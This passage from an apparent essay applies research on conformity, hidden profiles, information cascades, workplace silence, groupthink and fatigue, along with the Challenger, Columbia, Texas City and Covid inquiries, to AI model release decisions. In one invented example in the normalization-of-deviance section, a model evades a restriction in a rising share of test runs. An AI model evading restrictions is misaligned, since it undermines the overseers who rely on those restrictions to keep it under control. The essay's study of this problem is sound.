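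The 33% figure is close to Asch's 36.8%, but the experiments differed. Some of the Swiss comparisons were deliberately difficult, and 61% of the participants were women, who conformed somewhat more than men in Bond and Smith's review. The result shows that the effect persists, but it is poor evidence about whether conformity has declined since 1956.

Franzen and Mader then asked the same participants five political questions, such as whether trade unions in Switzerland should have more power. On that question, 72% of participants said yes when the rest of the group said yes, and 29% said yes when the rest said no. The gap averaged 38 percentage points across the five questions. No participants answered alone, so the gap combines the group's influence toward yes with its influence toward no. The participants may also have cared little about these questions, and some had just spent ten rounds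 getting used to going along with the group.

The groups in Asch's experiments and their replications did not discuss their answers. Mallinson and Hatemi's *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (2018) describes an experiment with 58 people in which some participants discussed a local political issue face to face for 30 to 45 minutes, while others read information that contradicted their opinion. According to Franzen and Mader, 38% changed their opinion after the discussion and 8% after the reading. The discussions also exposed participants to arguments, so some may have changed their minds for good reasons.

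### From lines to release decisions

People who decide on a release usually know each other, whereas many participants in these experiments faced strangers. The evidence is mixed on whether people conform more among friends. At one of Asch's three colleges, participants often knew the rest of the group and were sometimes friends with them. These participants seemed the most troubled by disagreeing, but they made errors 33% of the time, compared with 43% and 39% at the other colleges, and the differences were not significant. Bond and Smith also found little difference between friends and strangers overall, although one Japanese study found much more conformity among friends.

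Belonging to the same group seems to matter more than friendship. American participants conformed less when the majority came from a group they did not identify with. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a 2019 replication in Bosnia and Herzegovina by Ušto and colleagues with a similar result. In another version of Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, the students still sat behind partitions, but each member of the five most accurate groups would win a pair of Broadway tickets. Errors rose from 5.9 to 12.5, even though the prize was for accuracy. Seven of the 15 students mentioned feeling an obligation to the others, which nobody did in the version without a prize. The experiment was small, but staff at an AI company share much more than a chance at a prize, so they should conform more than strangers do.

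The evidence available before a release is also much less clear than the length of a line. People should conform more when they are less sure of their own judgment, and most of the research supports this. In one of Asch's variations, participants made errors 57% of the time when the lines differed by a quarter of an inch, and 26% when they differed by three-quarters. Deutsch and Gerard's students made more errors when they had to remember the lines. Exceptions include a Canadian study by Lalancette and Standing, which used a more ambiguous task and found no conformity.

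When the facts are unclear, though, deferring to others is often correct. Suppose a reviewer is right 70% of the time, and three equally good colleagues all disagree with her. If both answers were equally likely at the outset and everyone judged independently, she has only about a 16% chance of being right. But if two of the colleagues merely repeated the third's answer, they add no evidence, and her chance is 50%. Many of Asch's participants went along with the majority even though they suspected that the others were just following the first person to speak. A release committee could make the same mistake if its members all rely on one person's reading of the test results.

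Higher stakes have reduced conformity in some experiments and increased it in others. Franzen and Mader found that small payments reduced conformity, but they describe earlier studies with conflicting results. In a 1996 experiment by Baron and colleagues, 90 people tried to identify or describe men they had seen, after hearing wrong answers from two others. Offering $20 to the most accurate participants cut conformity by about half, to 15%, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. In a later online experiment, people who could earn up to $3 for a correct answer to a trivia question were more likely to choose the most popular answer.

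This pattern makes sense if people who badly want to be right trust their own eyes on easy questions and other people on hard ones. Release decisions are hard, so high stakes may increase conformity. But Baron and colleagues' sample was small, and no experiment has used stakes close to those of releasing a dangerous model. The experimenters also paid participants for being right, whereas a reviewer who correctly delays a launch may get no reward, and may be worse off if colleagues think she was wrong.

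Participants usually faced a majority of their equals, while a safety adviser may have to contradict the chief executive. The line experiments provide almost no support for expecting more conformity in that case, even though a chief executive can affect the adviser's career and may know things that she does not. Bond and Smith mention one study that varied whether the majority ranked above or below the participant, and another that presented its members as patients, technicians or physicians. Both found negligible differences in conformity.

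But a physician is no better than a patient at judging the length of a line, and has no reason to care if someone disagrees about it. Chief executives often care a lot about a launch date. At OpenAI, company leadership also appoints the members of the group that advises it on safety. The experiments on rank are therefore weak evidence of whether an adviser would speak up, and studies of silence at work test this more directly.

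## How groups lose information and dissent

People in a release meeting have usually seen different evidence, unlike the people in Asch's experiments, who could all see the same lines. They can therefore reach the wrong decision even if nobody gives in to pressure. Members may not mention facts that only they know, and later speakers may follow earlier ones. People with doubts may take each other's silence for agreement, and junior staff may not contradict senior staff. These failures need different remedies. For example, a secret ballot protects an adviser who is afraid of the chief executive, but it doesn't bring out a test result that only one voter has seen.

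### Facts that only one person knows

A hidden profile is a group task in which members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each holds alone. In a hypothetical example, three reviewers meet to decide whether to launch a model.

| Who knows it | Reasons to launch | Reasons to delay |
|---|---|---|
| All three reviewers | Test scores are below the danger threshold; the last model caused no known harm; filters block most harmful requests; early customers report no problems | Outside testers had only a week |
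| Cybersecurity reviewer only | None | The model completed an attack when it had a better tool; one test crashed and nobody reran it |
| Biology reviewer only | None | An expert got dangerous advice by rewording a question; the laboratory test left out the hardest step |
| Safeguards reviewer only | None | Filters work poorly in some languages; the team that bans abusive users is two weeks behind |

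Suppose three reviewers each know four reasons to launch and three to delay. If the reasons matter equally, all three will arrive wanting to launch. Together they know seven reasons to delay, but a show of hands at the start of the meeting would reveal none of them.

The example copies a pattern that Stasser and Titus (1985) described in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. They asked groups of four students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while the others each had four of both. In some groups, every member read everything. In the rest, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, with a different two for each person. The experimenters warned everyone that other members might have information they lacked.

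Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A, the best candidate. Only 18% of the 38 groups with divided information did, which is worse than picking a name at random. Discussion tended to strengthen members' first impressions rather than correct them. In one version, support for a weaker candidate rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% afterward. The seven groups with divided information that chose A all had at least two members who already preferred him.

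Probability explains part of this. If each person independently mentions a fact they know with probability p, a group of n people will mention a fact they all know with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, but a fact only one of them knows with probability p. With three reviewers and p = 0.3, these chances are 66% and 30%. In the example above, the reviewers would mention on average about 2.6 reasons to launch and 2.5 to delay, so the evidence would sound evenly balanced.

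People also tend to argue for what they already prefer. If the reviewers mention each reason to launch with probability 0.4 and each reason to delay with probability 0.2, about 3.1 reasons to launch and 1.7 reasons to delay come up in the meeting. Inviting more people does little to help. If each of eight reviewers has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, the chance that somebody mentions a fact they all know rises to 94%, but the chance for a fact that only one of them knows stays at 30%.

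Later research has repeated this result many times. Lu and colleagues combined 65 studies in 2012 and found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were divided this way, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Jarrett (2009) describes another analysis, of 72 studies and 4,795 groups, in which groups spent most of their time on information that everyone already had. The groups did better on problems with a correct answer than on matters of judgment, and release decisions depend mostly on judgment.

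More discussion doesn't help a group decide well unless its members discuss facts they don't all know. In Winquist and Larson's *Information pooling* (1998), groups of three tried to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups mostly discussed what all three members knew, but only how much they discussed unshared facts affected the quality of their decisions.

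Paying people to be right doesn't stop groups from losing information. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, gave each fact an explicit score and offered money for choosing the best option, but groups still did worse than chance. They drew attention to memory, since people can't share what they have forgotten. Stasser and Titus had likewise taken away the candidate descriptions before the discussion began. Members of a release committee can keep their reports in front of them, so they should forget less.

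Other experiments suggest that many groups would fail even if they exchanged every fact, because people give less weight to evidence that contradicts their first preference. People may also withhold facts on purpose. *Motivated information processing in group decision making* (Toma and Vasiljevic, 2012) questions the usual assumption that group members are simply cooperating. For instance, a product manager whose bonus depends on the launch date may not volunteer a customer's complaint.

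Groups seem to do better when members disagree at the start. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues studied 135 groups of three that were choosing among four job candidates. Groups whose members all initially preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that began divided found the right candidate more often, even when no member had preferred that candidate at the start. Stasser and Titus had expected the same benefit, but only 2 of their 17 divided groups chose the best candidate. The later experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues deserves more weight because it was much larger.

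These studies show what happens when private facts point away from the group's first preference, but not how often that happens at work, because the experimenters created the conflict deliberately. They also made each fact fairly unimportant. A biologist who has seen a model give dangerous advice would probably recognize that it matters and say so. The results therefore apply better to small oddities that look harmless separately.

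OpenAI's Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report should help, because they put facts from different teams into documents that every member of the advisory group can read. They help less if members read only their own chapters, and they don't help with facts that nobody wrote down.

### Following the first speakers

When people speak in turn, what most of them know can stay hidden, even if they have no wish to please each other. Economists call this an information cascade. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch set out the theory in 1992.

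Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each of seven reviewers has studied it separately and reached a private view that is right 70% of the time. They vote aloud, one after another, without giving reasons. The first two each vote according to their own view, and both say "launch." The third privately thinks the model is dangerous. She knows of two views in favor of launching and one against, all equally reliable, so the chance that the model is safe is:

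(0.7² × 0.3) / (0.7² × 0.3 + 0.3² × 0.7) = 70%

The third reviewer therefore votes to launch, whatever her own view. The fourth reviewer can work this out, so he learns nothing from her vote and is in the same position she was. He and the remaining three vote to launch for the same reason. The company sees seven votes to launch, but they reflect only two reviewers' evidence.

When seven reviewers vote in turn, all seven will be wrong if the first two are both wrong, which happens 9% of the time. If they voted without hearing each other, all seven would be wrong only about once in 4,600 cases. After a unanimous vote to launch, the chance that the model is dangerous is therefore about 16% if the reviewers voted in turn, but less than 0.3% if they voted independently.

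The order of speaking has a smaller effect on how often the majority is right. A majority of seven independent reviewers would be wrong 13% of the time. In the cascade, the majority would be wrong 17% of the time if each reviewer follows her own view when the evidence is evenly split. With seven people, the main danger is that a unanimous vote makes everyone far too confident. The cascade wastes more evidence in a bigger group. A majority of a hundred independent reviewers would almost never be wrong, but the cascade would still be wrong about 16% of the time.

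Real people often give their own information more weight than people in the model do, which can break a cascade. In most meetings, people can also explain their votes, so if the third reviewer says what worried her, the others learn about her concern even if she votes to launch.

### When seven reviewers count as fewer

Reviewers who never hear each other's views can still make the same mistakes if they have read the same report or learned the same methods. A formula for the effective number of independent reviewers shows how large this effect is.

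Suppose n reviewers each estimate the probability that a model will cause serious harm, and the company takes the average. Their errors are typically the same size, and the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is c. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error. If the variance of one reviewer's error is σ², the variance of the average error is σ² × (1 + (n − 1)c) / n. For m independent reviewers it would be σ² / m. Setting these equal and solving for m gives:

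effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

With seven reviewers and a correlation of 0.6, the effective number is 7 / 4.6, or about 1.5.

| Correlation of errors | 7 reviewers count as | 50 reviewers count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 8.5 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding reviewers can never raise their effective number above 1/c, where c is the correlation between reviewers. When the correlation is 0.6, that limit is about 1.7. Two reviewers with a correlation of 0.1 count as 1.8, slightly more than fifty reviewers with a correlation of 0.6.

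Nobody appears to have measured this correlation in a release committee, so 0.6 is only an illustration. The formula applies to averages of numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide to yes-or-no votes. Agreement alone doesn't show that the correlation is high, since competent reviewers also agree when they are all correct. A company could learn more by checking whether reviewers used different evidence and whether they missed the same faults in the past.

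Counting votes can mislead even when everyone reasons correctly. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two facts that suggest guilt, and each knows a different fact that suggests innocence. Each would vote "guilty," and a method that treated the votes as independent would assign that verdict high confidence. If they pooled their evidence, they would have three facts for innocence and two for guilt.

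*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* argues that people often fail to allow for repetition, so an argument gains weight each time somebody makes it. If three managers each mention the same reassuring test score, the rest of the meeting may feel that there are three reasons to launch.

A shared report brings out facts that one team would otherwise have kept to itself, but if the report contains an error, every reader may repeat the error.

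### Silence

When a chair asks "Any objections?" and nobody speaks, the chair and the members may all conclude that everyone else agrees. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people in a group privately hold a view but believe that most of the others don't.

If five of seven advisers doubt that a model is ready, and each will object only after someone else has, nobody objects. All five then leave the meeting more convinced that nobody else had doubts, and may be less willing to speak next time. James Westphal and Michael Bednar found a similar pattern on company boards in a 2005 study based on surveys of outside directors. Directors of poorly performing companies tended to underestimate how many colleagues shared their concerns about strategy. Those concerns were then less likely to come up in meetings, and the companies were more likely to keep the failing strategy.

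People may also stay silent because they expect speaking up to harm them. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a study published in 2003, and 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Their most common reason was fear that others would see them as negative or as troublemakers. The percentage is unreliable because the sample was small and came from only a handful of industries. It would also include anyone who had felt this way just once in their career.

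Employees can stay silent even when their boss isn't a bully. James Detert and Amy Edmondson found in 2011 that employees hold unspoken rules about when it is safe to speak, such as not embarrassing the boss in public and not raising a problem without solid data or a solution. Before a release, the rule about solid data would keep people from raising the concerns a committee most needs to hear early, such as a few strange transcripts that nobody can explain yet.

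A senior person's manner can greatly affect whether junior people speak up. In a randomized experiment by Maria Salazar and colleagues (2014), 55 medical students assisted a surgeon in a simulated operation. The surgeon encouraged some students to speak up and discouraged others, then told them to do something that was clearly a mistake. About 80% of the encouraged students questioned the instruction, compared with about 30% of the discouraged students. The effect may be smaller among executives, because a safety lead is much closer in rank to a chief executive than a medical student is to a surgeon. But it could also be larger, because a chief executive has lasting power over a safety lead's career, and the surgeon had only just met the students and had no such power over them.

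A concern may also have to pass through several managers before it reaches anyone who can act on it. If each of three managers passes on 70% of the concerns they hear, only 34% reach the top, even though each manager could reasonably believe they pass on most bad news.

### Groupthink

Groupthink, the best-known theory of why close groups make poor decisions, connects many of these problems. The psychologist Irving Janis introduced it in 1972 to explain disasters such as the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, the lack of preparation for the attack on Pearl Harbor, and the escalation of the Vietnam War.

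Janis thought close groups were in danger of deciding badly when they were also cut off from outside advice, had a leader who stated his preference early, lacked an orderly way of comparing options, and were under such stress that members saw little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's. People in this position rely heavily on each other for reassurance, and objections threaten it. They keep their doubts to themselves, overestimate how much the others agree, and put pressure on anyone who dissents. Some protect the leader from unwelcome information. The group then considers few options, doesn't reexamine its favorite, and makes no plan in case that option fails.

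Janis's best argument came from comparing two decisions by much the same people. After the Bay of Pigs, President Kennedy changed how his advisers worked. He brought in outsiders, told his advisers to question everything, and sometimes stayed away so that they would speak freely. Janis thought that many of the same men handled the Cuban missile crisis much better eighteen months later. If he was right, a better procedure could have prevented the earlier failure, which was not due to a lack of ability.

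AI companies would meet some of Janis's conditions before a launch. Their leaders work closely together, keep deliberations confidential, face strong competitors, and may have announced a release date. His theory is therefore relevant to release decisions, though this isn't evidence that it is correct.

The main weakness of Janis's groupthink research is that he chose most of his cases because they had ended badly. Finding silence and false agreement in failed decisions doesn't show that they caused the failures, because successful decisions may have involved just as much of both. Janis did study a few successes, but too few for a real comparison, and he knew how every case had ended. One of those successes, the Cuban missile crisis, also depended on Soviet decisions and luck to end peacefully.

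Turner and Pratkanis noted in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (1998) that the idea of groupthink spread rapidly through textbooks and the press, while researchers did little to test it. In a review published the same year, James Esser found support for some parts of the theory but little for the claim that cohesion is the central cause. Matie Flowers had found in an early laboratory test that groups with an open leader proposed more solutions and used more facts than groups with a directive leader, but that cohesion made no difference.

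In 1998, Roderick Kramer re-examined Janis's cases using records that had since become public. He argued that political calculation largely guided President Kennedy's decisions on Cuba and President Johnson's on Vietnam. On this account, a president who had heard every objection might still have gone ahead because he feared looking weak. A chief executive who understands the safety evidence but fears losing customers to a rival could likewise go ahead with a release, and better discussion would not change that decision.

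Based on this evidence, a chief executive who announces a preference before anyone else has spoken is a bigger concern for AI companies than close friendships among their leaders, which give little reason to worry.

### Tired and hurried groups

Sleep loss could make each of these problems worse, but the evidence is mixed. In *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* (Häusser, Leder and colleagues, 2016), 96 students estimated the flight distances between pairs of European cities. About half had been awake for 24 hours. After each estimate, the students saw advice from a supposed earlier participant, described as ranking either 7th or 52nd out of 100 for accuracy, and could revise their answer.

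On average, the tired students moved 43% of the way toward the advice, and the rested ones moved 34%. A student who first guessed 400 kilometers and then saw advice of 500 would end up at 443 if tired and 434 if rested. The difference was clear only with the mediocre adviser, where tired students moved 34% of the way and rested students 22%. With the good adviser, they moved 53% and 47%, a difference that could be due to chance.

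Taking more advice wasn't necessarily a mistake. The mediocre adviser's estimates were off by 55% on average, about as much as the tired students' own first guesses. Averaging two equally good estimates usually gives a better one if their errors differ. The good adviser improved the tired students' accuracy more than the rested students'. In a release meeting, though, the advice often comes from people who have read the same report and lost as much sleep, so following it corrects fewer errors.

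Tired people may also give up views they hold firmly. *Sleep Deprivation Disrupts the Gatekeeping Role of Confidence in Belief Updating* describes two experiments, with 36 and 49 people, who each took part both rested and after 24 hours awake. Without sleep, they changed their beliefs more after hearing what a peer thought, and their initial confidence did less to stop them from changing their minds. A committee may therefore be unable to rely on its most confident expert to hold out against the others after a sleepless night.

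This seems to conflict with the finding that sleep-deprived people stick to plans that have stopped working. Sleep loss may make people worse at learning from results but more likely to follow other people, which would explain both findings. If so, a tired reviewer might overlook a worrying test result but quickly accept a colleague's assurance that it doesn't matter. No experiment has tested both tendencies in the same committee.

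Faber, Häusser and Kerr (2015) argue in *Sleep deprivation impairs and caffeine enhances my performance* that working together can either reduce or increase the harm from sleep loss. In a study of 171 British army officer cadets who solved math problems alone or in teams, tired individuals did worse than alert ones, but tired teams did as well as alert teams, according to Safety+Health's *Researchers suggest working in a team when fatigued*. Daniel Frings, who led the study, suggested in ISHN's *Teamwork can help overcome fatigue, study finds* (2011) that teams are more motivated and can compare solutions. Comparing solutions works well in math because people can usually recognize the right answer once somebody has found it, but a release committee can't check its answer that way.

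Negotiation is a better comparison, because each side has to discover what the other knows. *Sleep Deprivation and Negotiation* (Halfmann, Hüffmeier and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 398 people. In the first, pairs bargained over the sale of a car. The buyer cared most about the warranty and the seller about the interest rate, so both could gain by conceding the issue they cared less about. Pairs who had been up all night averaged 11,780 points together and rested pairs 11,480, a difference well within chance. The other two experiments also found no harm from sleep deprivation. Tired negotiators reported feeling more energetic as the talks went on, which suggests they were making an extra effort.

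Those pairs had a personal reason to reveal what they wanted, and their talks lasted half an hour at most. People seem less willing to share information when they have to give something up to do it. Greer, Matthews and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of sleep deprivation on distributed team performance and cohesion*, kept 22 people awake for 62 hours and had them play a computer game in teams. Each player could see some barriers that were invisible to the others, but had to pause their own work to reveal them. As the hours passed, players put less of their effort into revealing barriers, and the teams' scores fell.

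Lutton (2026) reports in *Sleep deprivation impairs teamwork, productivity* that cooperation was noticeably lower by hour 21 without sleep, so a single all-nighter could be enough to reduce it. The experiment was small, and the players worked separately rather than talking in a room. Still, a tired engineer who finds something odd at midnight faces a similar choice between writing it up for another team and finishing her own work.

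Tired people may be worse at receiving information than at giving it. *Sleep deprivation and its effects on communication during individual and collaborative tasks* reports an experiment with 183 people in which sleep-deprived participants were slower and less accurate when they followed instructions for building a model, but performance improved when they gave the instructions. This suggests that the people listening to a safety briefing may need sleep more than the person presenting it.

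Deadlines probably harm discussion more reliably than one sleepless night does, because people can make up for tiredness in a short meeting by trying harder, but they can't create more time for questions. Carsten De Dreu found in 2003 that negotiators under time pressure revised their assumptions about the other side less and reached worse joint agreements. He attributed this to hurried people wanting closure, meaning any firm answer that ends the uncertainty. Halfmann and colleagues found no harm from sleep loss on much the same kind of task.

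Experiments by Janice Kelly and Steven Karau suggest that time pressure makes groups rely more on the preferences their members bring to a discussion. This can help if those preferences are right, but if they are wrong because each member has seen only part of the evidence, the group needs time to discover the mistake.

No experiment seems to have combined sleep loss, a deadline and group pressure, but the cascade example illustrates how their effects could add up. If tiredness and haste lower each reviewer's accuracy from 70% to 60%, the chance that a unanimous vote to launch is wrong rises from 16% to 31%. If the reviewers are also so ready to take advice that they all follow the first speaker, seven votes carry no more information than one, and the chance rises to 40%.

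## What inquiries into failed decisions found

Real organizations sometimes face tiredness, a deadline and group pressure at once. Official inquiries have reconstructed some decisions made under these conditions almost hour by hour, using memos, private messages and timecards that psychologists rarely get to see. These records are usually reliable about what people did, less reliable about why they did it, and least reliable about whether tiredness or haste changed the decision.

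### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven crew members. An O-ring, a rubber seal in a joint of one of the booster rockets, had failed. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned the evening before that cold would make the rings stiff and slow to seal. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* contains long extracts from their testimony.

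NASA had called off a launch on January 27 because of wind and rescheduled it for the next morning, when forecasters expected about 26°F. At 8:45 p.m. Eastern time, Thiokol's staff in Utah began a conference call with managers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight.

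The 53°F flight had the worst leak of soot past a ring, but a flight at 75°F had also leaked. When people on the call asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, objected to Thiokol inventing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch. He said such a limit might force NASA to wait until April.

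Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague argued against launching until they felt nobody was listening. The most senior of four managers then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat," and the four managers made the decision. Thiokol recommended launching at about 11 p.m. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke.

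Several people on the call disagreed. Boisjoly thought he had done all he could. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay after the call ended. But Marshall's director testified that he heard the next morning that Thiokol and Marshall were unanimous. Four other senior officials, including the launch director and the manager of the whole shuttle program, told the Commission they had not known about Thiokol's objections.

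Charts, a fax and many witnesses support this account, but the motives of Thiokol's managers are harder to establish. The Rogers Commission concluded that they reversed themselves to accommodate a major customer, but one of the four testified that NASA's reaction hadn't made much difference to him. The managers also had a technical argument, because the rings had still sealed in tests after engineers cut large pieces out of them.

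Lund's own explanation may be the most useful one for an AI company. Thiokol normally had to prove to NASA that its boosters were ready, but that evening, he said, it was trying to prove that they would fail, and it couldn't. Nobody could have proved it, because five of the joints held even on the fatal flight, as the physicist and Commission member Richard Feynman pointed out. If executives ask a safety team to show that a model is dangerous, instead of the product team to show that it is safe, the same ambiguous test results can lead to the opposite decision.

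### How tired the managers were

For an appendix on sleep in the Rogers Commission's report on the Challenger accident, investigators interviewed people at Marshall and at the launch site who had taken part in the call about whether to launch. They asked about the five days before the accident. Because of the canceled launch on January 27, some key managers had slept very little the night before the call, or had been on duty for a very long time after getting up early. The appendix suggests that this may have contributed significantly to the atmosphere of the call, but the Commission avoided specific conclusions about its effect on anyone's judgment.

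Some later writers have been less careful in linking Challenger to lack of sleep. *Catastrophes, Sleep, and Public Policy* (1988), by Merrill Mitler and colleagues, helped make it a standard example. But the appendix charts the sleep of Marshall's staff, and it was Thiokol's managers in Utah who changed their recommendation. Their private discussion began at about 8:30 p.m. local time. Tired NASA managers might have been more rigid or harsher with Thiokol than rested ones, but nobody can tell from the record.

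The appendix has better evidence about a near miss three weeks earlier. On January 6, less than five minutes before another shuttle was due to launch, console operators misread an error message, pressed "Continue" and accidentally drained 18,000 pounds of liquid oxygen from its fuel tank. The launch stopped with 31 seconds to go, and only because the oxygen had made an engine inlet too cold. The operators were 11 hours into their third 12-hour night shift in a row, and the contractor's own report listed fatigue as a major factor, along with a poor display, inadequate training and too few staff. A lapse in monitoring like theirs is easier to attribute to lost sleep than a judgment about ambiguous evidence like the one on the conference call.

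### Normalization of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, but that over several years everyone involved, engineers included, had come to accept damage to the O-rings as normal. She called this normalization of deviance. She drew her conclusion from the Commission's report, interview transcripts and other records. She had started out expecting something closer to the simplest account of Challenger, in which engineers knew the danger and managers under pressure overruled them. She studied corporate misconduct, and early press coverage had suggested that she would find some, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*.

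Engineers and managers came to accept the risk in small steps. The designers had not expected hot gas to erode the rings. When it did, engineers studied the damage, calculated that the ring had plenty of margin left, and accepted the risk. When similar damage recurred, it was within the range they had already accepted. Worse damage in 1985 led to a formal restriction on launches, which Mulloy then waived for six flights in a row. The booster project did not classify the erosion as an anomaly, so it did not produce the reports that would have alerted more senior managers. Even Boisjoly had taken part. His main chart on the night of the call came unchanged from an earlier presentation, and it set out the reasons for continuing to fly.

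In an invented example, an AI company finds that a model evades a restriction in 1% of test runs. Staff investigate, find a plausible explanation and release the model. Over the next four models, the rate rises to 2%, 3%, 5% and 7%. Each time, the increase looks small and the previous release has caused no harm. The company reaches a rate that everyone would have rejected at the start, without anyone deciding that it is acceptable.

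A run of successes makes this kind of drift feel justified. Mulloy pointed out that the shuttle had flown 24 times under the existing launch rules. But even if each flight had a 5% chance of ending in disaster, there would be a 29% chance of 24 successes in a row.

The two accounts of Challenger are partly compatible. Normalization explains why Marshall's managers weren't alarmed by ring damage, while customer pressure seems to better explain why Thiokol changed its recommendation within half an hour. But the accounts suggest different remedies. If managers overrode a sound warning, giving the engineers more authority would have helped. If the whole organization had stopped seeing the damage as a warning, rested and unhurried people might have launched too, and the best protection would have been a limit set before the first flight that was hard to waive.

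### Columbia and the images nobody took

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. The shuttle broke up when it reentered the atmosphere on February 1, killing seven people. Foam had often come off before, but according to a NASA case study (2013), this was only the seventh known loss from that part of the tank, and nobody had seen such a large piece hit so late in the ascent.

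Engineers who saw film of the strike wanted military satellites or telescopes to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests for images and at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage, in a passage reprinted by Spaceflight Now. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked whether anyone had a formal requirement for the pictures, found none because the engineers had not gone through the official channel, and stopped the request. As with Challenger, the engineers had to show that there was a problem before they could get the evidence that would have shown it. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible, but never sent it.

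The Board also documented schedule pressure. NASA had promised to finish the core of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, and managers received a screen saver that counted down to that date. Columbia was on a science mission that didn't involve the station, but a serious inquiry into foam could have delayed later station flights. According to the *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts*, this pressure made managers increasingly willing to accept substandard parts because earlier flights had succeeded.

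The claim that the 2004 date led Ham to refuse the images is an inference. The managers had two weeks between the foam strike and the shuttle's return, so they weren't short of time in the way that people in experiments on time pressure are. Their team met only five times in that period. The date may have made the foam an unwelcome subject rather than shortened anyone's deliberation. An AI company could have the same problem if a safety finding about this month's model would threaten next year's product plan.

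Harold Gehman, who led the Board, told Congress during the investigation that nobody knew whether photographs would have saved the crew, the journalist Tim Furniss reported. The Board later judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but possible if NASA had understood the damage early enough. Gehman's criticism of the process holds whether or not photographs would have saved the crew, because the managers turned down information that would have been easy to get about a danger they didn't understand.

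### Twenty-nine days in a row at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators restarting a unit after maintenance had pumped flammable liquid into a tower for three hours without letting any out, and the tower overflowed. This case has the clearest evidence of chronic sleep loss of the four.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) documents from company records that the control board operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 consecutive days. Three colleagues had worked for 31, 33 and 37 days in a row. Daily 12-hour shifts come to 84 hours a week, within the range that journalists have reported at AI companies. The operator said he had been sleeping five to six hours a night and felt most rested with seven, so the investigators estimated that he had lost about 43.5 hours of sleep over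 the 29 days.

During the morning, the pressure in the tower spiked several times. The operators worked to lower it but didn't adequately question why it kept rising. The investigators described this as fixation, a typical effect of fatigue, and concluded that fatigue was a likely contributing factor. The operators' behavior fits the laboratory finding that people short of sleep have trouble abandoning a mistaken idea.

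But a well-rested operator could easily have made the same mistake. Shortly before the explosion, his instruments showed the liquid in the tower at about 8 feet and falling, when it was at 158 feet. A backup alarm had failed, and the glass for checking the level by eye was too dirty to read. The control system displayed the flow into the unit and the flow out of it on different screens. A supervisor who had left for a family emergency phoned in at around 1 p.m. and suggested a way to relieve the pressure, but he didn't raise the possibility that the tower was too full either.

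The operator was also overloaded. BP had estimated that his ordinary duties on three units took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift, and he had the restart on top of that. A supervisor had told managers five months earlier that the job needed two people. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) mainly blamed organizational failings at every level of BP, including years of cuts to staffing and training. More sleep would have fixed only part of the problem, as in the trials of doctors' hours.

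The investigators also considered whether phone calls and a safety meeting in the control room had distracted the operator. After checking the call records and control data, they decided that the calls and meeting probably hadn't. This check is a strength of the investigation, because inquiries don't always test their theories this way.

### When waiting does the harm

At NASA and BP, people went ahead when they should have stopped. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry studied decisions in which the danger was acting too late. If infections double every three and a half days, a week's delay quadruples them. The closest equivalent at an AI company would be deciding whether to withdraw a model that is already causing harm.

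The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the four governments of the United Kingdom often did "too little, too late," according to its *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025). In *Module 2 Report*, the Inquiry's chair, Hallett, stated that locking down a week earlier in March 2020 would have prevented about 23,000 of the deaths in England's first wave, or 48%.

That figure is a model's estimate of something that didn't happen. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse the Inquiry of presenting speculative modeling as fact. Both sides have a stake in the argument, because the estimate came from Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London, whose models had informed the government's advisers, and Heneghan was among the dissenting scientists whom Prime Minister Boris Johnson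 consulted in September 2020.

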